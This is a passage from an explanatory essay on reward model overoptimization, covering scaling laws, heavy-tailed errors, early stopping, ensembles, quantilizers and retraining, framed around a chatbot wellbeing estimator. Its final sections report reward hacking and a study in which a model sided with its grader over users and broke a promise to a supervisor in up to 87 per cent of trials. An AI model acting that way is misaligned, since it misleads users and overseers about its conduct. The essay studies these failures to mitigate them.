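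"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives the gain in gold score as d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant a sets how steeply the score rises at first, and a larger b makes it turn down sooner.

If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, with a gain of 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. This corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5.

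| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 0 |

With these constants, ten candidates give more than 70 per cent of the largest possible gain, and 60,000 candidates give a slightly smaller gain than 100 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

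For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times as large. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats of KL divergence and falls to zero after about 55. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe amount for one method doesn't indicate a safe amount for the other.

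Bell-curve noise like that in the earlier example with a thousand candidates can't explain the fall, because it only makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. Their example is a proxy that has learned to favour longer answers, the same flaw that made the companion trained on WorldPM's score write at maximum length.

### Size, data and accuracy

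Larger proxies withstood more optimization. As they grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, b fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. In their model, where true quality follows a bell curve, M comparisons and a KL divergence of K allow a gain of at most

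σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the chance that a reply is relevant to a new prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. A policy that may drift by K nats can do about as well as the best of e^K replies, which gives the first limit. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about the rest.

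Gains therefore grow very slowly with data. If p is 0.5, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support takes about a trillion comparisons. The formula also implies that a designer with ten times as many comparisons should allow only about 2.3 more nats of drift.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Peak gain closely followed the square root of ln M, though ln M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

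A more accurate proxy isn't always safer to optimize. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxies with the same accuracy on new pairs would withstand the same amount of optimization, and found weak evidence for this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) got a different result with language models that judge which of two stories is better. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in words first. The gold model was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes.

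The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But when the researchers trained story-writing policies on the judges' choices, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold-model score in seven of eight comparisons. Their average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, a win rate of about two in three.

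This result may partly reflect the gold model, which also gives verdicts without reasoning. Another large model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the verdict-only side 42 times, barely more than half. A second result doesn't depend on the difference in format. A reasoning judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2 per cent of pairs trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3 per cent.

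One likely reason is that accuracy counts all errors equally, while training pushes a policy toward particular ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes two harmful kinds. A very high score for a bad reply can make that reply the target of training, and a mediocre score can stall training near it for a long time.

The gold score also did not reflect a loss of variety like the one in the wedding stories. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94 per cent of the stories from a policy at its peak began with the same line.

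### Enormous errors

The damage from optimization also depends on how often the estimator makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call an error X heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x increases, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², so that one reply in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy could give such replies once in every thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least about 1,000 points, but its KL divergence from the original policy would be only about 0.02 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.002 points. The other 999 replies in every thousand would be no better than before.

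Kwa and colleagues prove that this can happen with any heavy-tailed error. For any target score and any limit on drift, some policy reaches that average score within that limit and does no more good than the starting model. If the errors in the example followed a standard bell curve, the same change would require about 500 million nats of drift. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true value grow without limit.

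Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. Using the best one for 1 per cent of replies would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, with a divergence of 13 nats from the original model. This is reassuring about those two models, but both are small, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice errors are probably not independent of quality.

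A designer can rule out enormous errors by keeping the score between fixed limits, for example by rewarding a classifier's probability instead of its log odds. Fixed limits don't prevent other failures. Echo-N1's yes-or-no reward only delayed reward hacking, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) finds that even when scores lie between 0 and 1, the risk of best-of-n selection depends on how replies are distributed near the top score.

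### Proxies that are safe to maximize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Such a proxy could be optimized without limit, but they show that it is almost impossible to achieve.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, so the robot will make the worse choice for the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom looks safe because it never ranks cleaning one room above cleaning two.

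But this holds only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also clean a room some of the time, the proxy can give a higher score to the worse policy. For example, a policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

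Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose among all such mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or when either reward is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't change this. For any finite list of policies, however, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist. An imperfect wellbeing estimator might therefore be safe for choosing among ten finished chatbots, even though a policy trained on it could raise the score while doing harm.

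Under this strict definition, a single tiny reversal anywhere makes a proxy hackable. The theorem doesn't give the size of the harm or the chance that training would lead to it.

### Stopping early and limiting drift

If the true reward rises before it falls, designers can try to stop optimizing before the fall. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when stopping early is provably safe. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction through it. Let θ be the angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction.

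At first, training moves straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. Each step now gains cos φ times as much proxy reward as an unobstructed one. In the worst case, the true direction lies a further θ away, and the true reward changes in proportion to cos(φ + θ). The change becomes negative once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, so the designer should stop when cos φ falls below sin θ. If θ is 30 degrees, that means stopping when a step gains less than half as much proxy reward as an unobstructed one.

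In small simulated environments such as grids and mazes of branching choices, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of runs. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimization as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall.

The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the designer thinks. A wellbeing estimator involves two angles, one between the score and what people feel, and one between what they feel and how their lives go. If these are 20 and 30 degrees, the angle between the score and how their lives go could be as large as 50. A designer who had measured only the first angle would keep optimizing until steps gained 34 per cent of the unobstructed amount, when stopping was already necessary at 77 per cent to be safe.

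A KL penalty is the usual practical substitute. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like early stopping, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, with or without the penalty. A strict penalty can also prevent real gains. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with drift measurements, reducing the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. But the policies trained on reasoning judges needed a stopping point. One peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had no special training.

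KL divergence is also an average, so it can stay low even when replies change greatly for a few people. Suppose a chatbot replies normally to 98 per cent of its users but gives the other 2 per cent replies it used to give only once in a thousand times. Its KL divergence is only 0.02 × ln(1,000), or about 0.14 nats. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also prevent nearly all useful training.

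*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes the policy more heavily for making a few extreme outputs much more likely. When the reward model's scores were heavy-tailed, the gold score rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but followed the reward model's score more closely under the Rényi penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a penalty that lets the policy move further from its starting point but steers it towards outputs that the reward model still judges accurately. This is closer to what a designer wants, since distance from the starting point matters only because the estimator becomes less reliable far from its training data.

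### Several estimators at once

If one estimator overrates a reply by mistake, others may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) therefore trains policies against several reward models. Designers can average the scores, subtract something for disagreement, or use only the lowest score. With scores of 7, 7 and 1, the average is 5 and the lowest is 1, so a reply that two of the three models overrate gains much less when only the lowest score counts. If all three models mistakenly give the reply a 7, it gets a 7 under every rule.

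*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members often make the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members had differed since pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much protection is lost. If J judges make equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they reduce error as much as

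J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Four real judges in their tests were worth only about 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would never be worth more than 1.8.

Comparing estimators with one another can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose three estimators each give a flattering reply a score of 7. The reply's true value might be 7, or it might be 3, with each estimator 4 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence can show which is true.

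Afrin and Shihab used their judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Combining five judges' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average, and the combined scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average.

The 17 models that rated images for different age groups made similar mistakes too. If their errors correlated at 0.43, as their estimates of the age differences did, all 17 would be worth about two independent models. Estimators that learn only from momentary ratings also all lack information about the rest of people's lives, however different their designs are.

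### Limits instead of weights

Meta added up its rewards with fixed weights, so a large enough gain in hearts can offset harm. Safe RLHF, which *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes, instead limits harm. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximizes the helpfulness score while keeping average predicted harm below a threshold. The weight on harm adjusts during training to enforce this limit.

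Suppose one kind of reply has an approval of 0.6 and a harm of 0.01, and a second kind has an approval of 0.9 and a harm of 0.20. If the reward is approval minus harm, the first kind scores 0.59 and the second scores 0.70, so the policy will use the second kind every time. If average harm must stay below 0.05, the policy can use the second kind only about a fifth of the time.

The policy can still choose who gets that fifth, so a limit on average harm doesn't protect the 2 per cent of users whom the policy might single out, unless the designer also sets limits for small groups. The harm model is another learned estimator with its own errors, and a policy optimized against it will tend to find replies whose harm the model underestimates. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* also describes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary training.

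*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a newer variant that requires the limit to hold with high confidence, not just on estimated average. This protects against sampling error, but it can't detect kinds of harm that the harm model was never trained to recognize. A model trained on single replies, for example, could miss a reassuring message that does harm only after the user has heard it every day for a month.

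### Choosing at random among good options

A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1 per cent of what a trusted generator would produce, rather than always taking the highest-scoring option. No output can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the generator. If one in a million of the generator's replies is disastrous, the quantilizer's chance of giving a disastrous reply is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the estimator gives disastrous replies the highest scores.

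*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for an agent that sometimes sees false rewards. The agent explores every state, then settles in a random one among those with high observed reward. If false rewards are rare compared with real ones, it loses little on average. An agent that chose the state with the highest observed reward could end up in one where the reward is false.

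*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the questions of where the trusted heap comes from and how large a share of it to pick from. Narrowing the share seems to improve performance while the risk grows, and the failure may be sudden.

Quantilizers offer little more protection than best-of-100, which has the same hundredfold limit. Their advantage is much greater over gradient ascent or long training, which have no such limit. The limit applies to each choice separately, so if a chatbot quantilizes ten replies in a row, some whole conversations can become 100^10 times as likely.

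A quantilizer protects against rare errors but not common ones. If a tenth of a chatbot's ordinary replies are flattering and the estimator scores flattery highest, the top 1 per cent could consist entirely of flattery. Kwa and colleagues found that the benefit can also disappear when errors are heavy-tailed and true value has a much lighter tail. As the score threshold rises, picking at random from the replies above it eventually does no more good than picking at random from all replies, although the harm stays within its limit.

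### Fresh labels

None of these methods corrects the estimator itself. A designer can do that by asking people to judge the optimized outputs, retraining the estimator on their answers, and then resuming optimization. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that this is needed because reward models learn from an early policy's outputs. Few of those outputs deserve a high score, so the models become unreliable when the policy improves enough to get high scores.

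The formula from Gao and colleagues gives an estimate of the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the gold score is higher by b · d · ln k than if it covers the same distance in one round. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, the gold score rises by 1.36 in one round and by about 2.3 in two. This assumes that a and b stay the same in each round, and the formula cannot hold for very short rounds.

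*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in a controlled setup. Overoptimization tended to decrease with each round, but the improvements also became smaller. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how much it could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization, so new labels may not fix a policy that is already overoptimized.

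Fresh labels are probably the best protection against errors in predicting what people feel, because they come from the cases where the policy is exploiting the estimator. They are expensive and correct only errors that labellers can notice. For example, if people like flattery, asking them about more flattering replies will make the estimator better at predicting how much they like it.

### Models that aim at the grader

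Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can. One sign of this ability would be that a model works out what its grader rewards and does that, regardless of what its developers want. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the automated grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. For the other copy, they said the reverse. If both copies write in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of users'. The researchers first tested the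 method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it mostly identified the right party.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run, without safety training, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model's tendency to side with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership grew as training progressed. This increase was clear in some coding tests and uncertain in others. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

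In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 9 per cent of the time when they said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

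Training models to hack their rewards also moved their choices further towards the grader's preference. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

All these tests involved coding, so they don't show how a companion chatbot would behave. If the same thing happened with a wellbeing estimator, the chatbot might comfort people because it had inferred that comfort scores well, and could stop when it believed something else was being scored. Fresh labels would be less useful against this, because a model that recognizes the labellers as graders can behave well for them. Ensembles would also be less useful if the model had learned what all their members reward.

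### Looking for the peak without a gold model

Every overoptimization curve here requires a gold score, and none exists for wellbeing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want. A large estimator trained on millions of pleasantness ratings could serve as a gold model for what people feel, but not for how well their lives go.

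The best stopping point for how people's lives go could come much earlier than the best one for how they feel. Suppose the gain in how people feel follows the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.2, so that it peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. Suppose the gain in how their lives go follows the same kind of curve with a = 0.5 and the same b. That gain peaks at d = 1.25, or about 12 candidates, and falls to zero at d = 2.5. A designer who stopped where people felt best would therefore lose the whole longer-term benefit. These constants are invented, but the measured curves don't rule out such a case.

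The shape of the curves probably carries over better than the numbers. The first few steps of optimization may therefore bring most of the benefit, so a designer who can't find the peak loses little by stopping well short of the highest score. Researchers could find the peak for ratings by saving a policy at several points in training and having people rate each version's replies, which Ziegler and colleagues didn't do. To find the peak for people's lives, they would have to randomly assign users to those versions and follow them for weeks. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions takes about 6,300 users per version, so testing five versions would take more than 30,000 people. Neighbouring versions near the peak would probably differ by even less, so telling them apart would take more people still.
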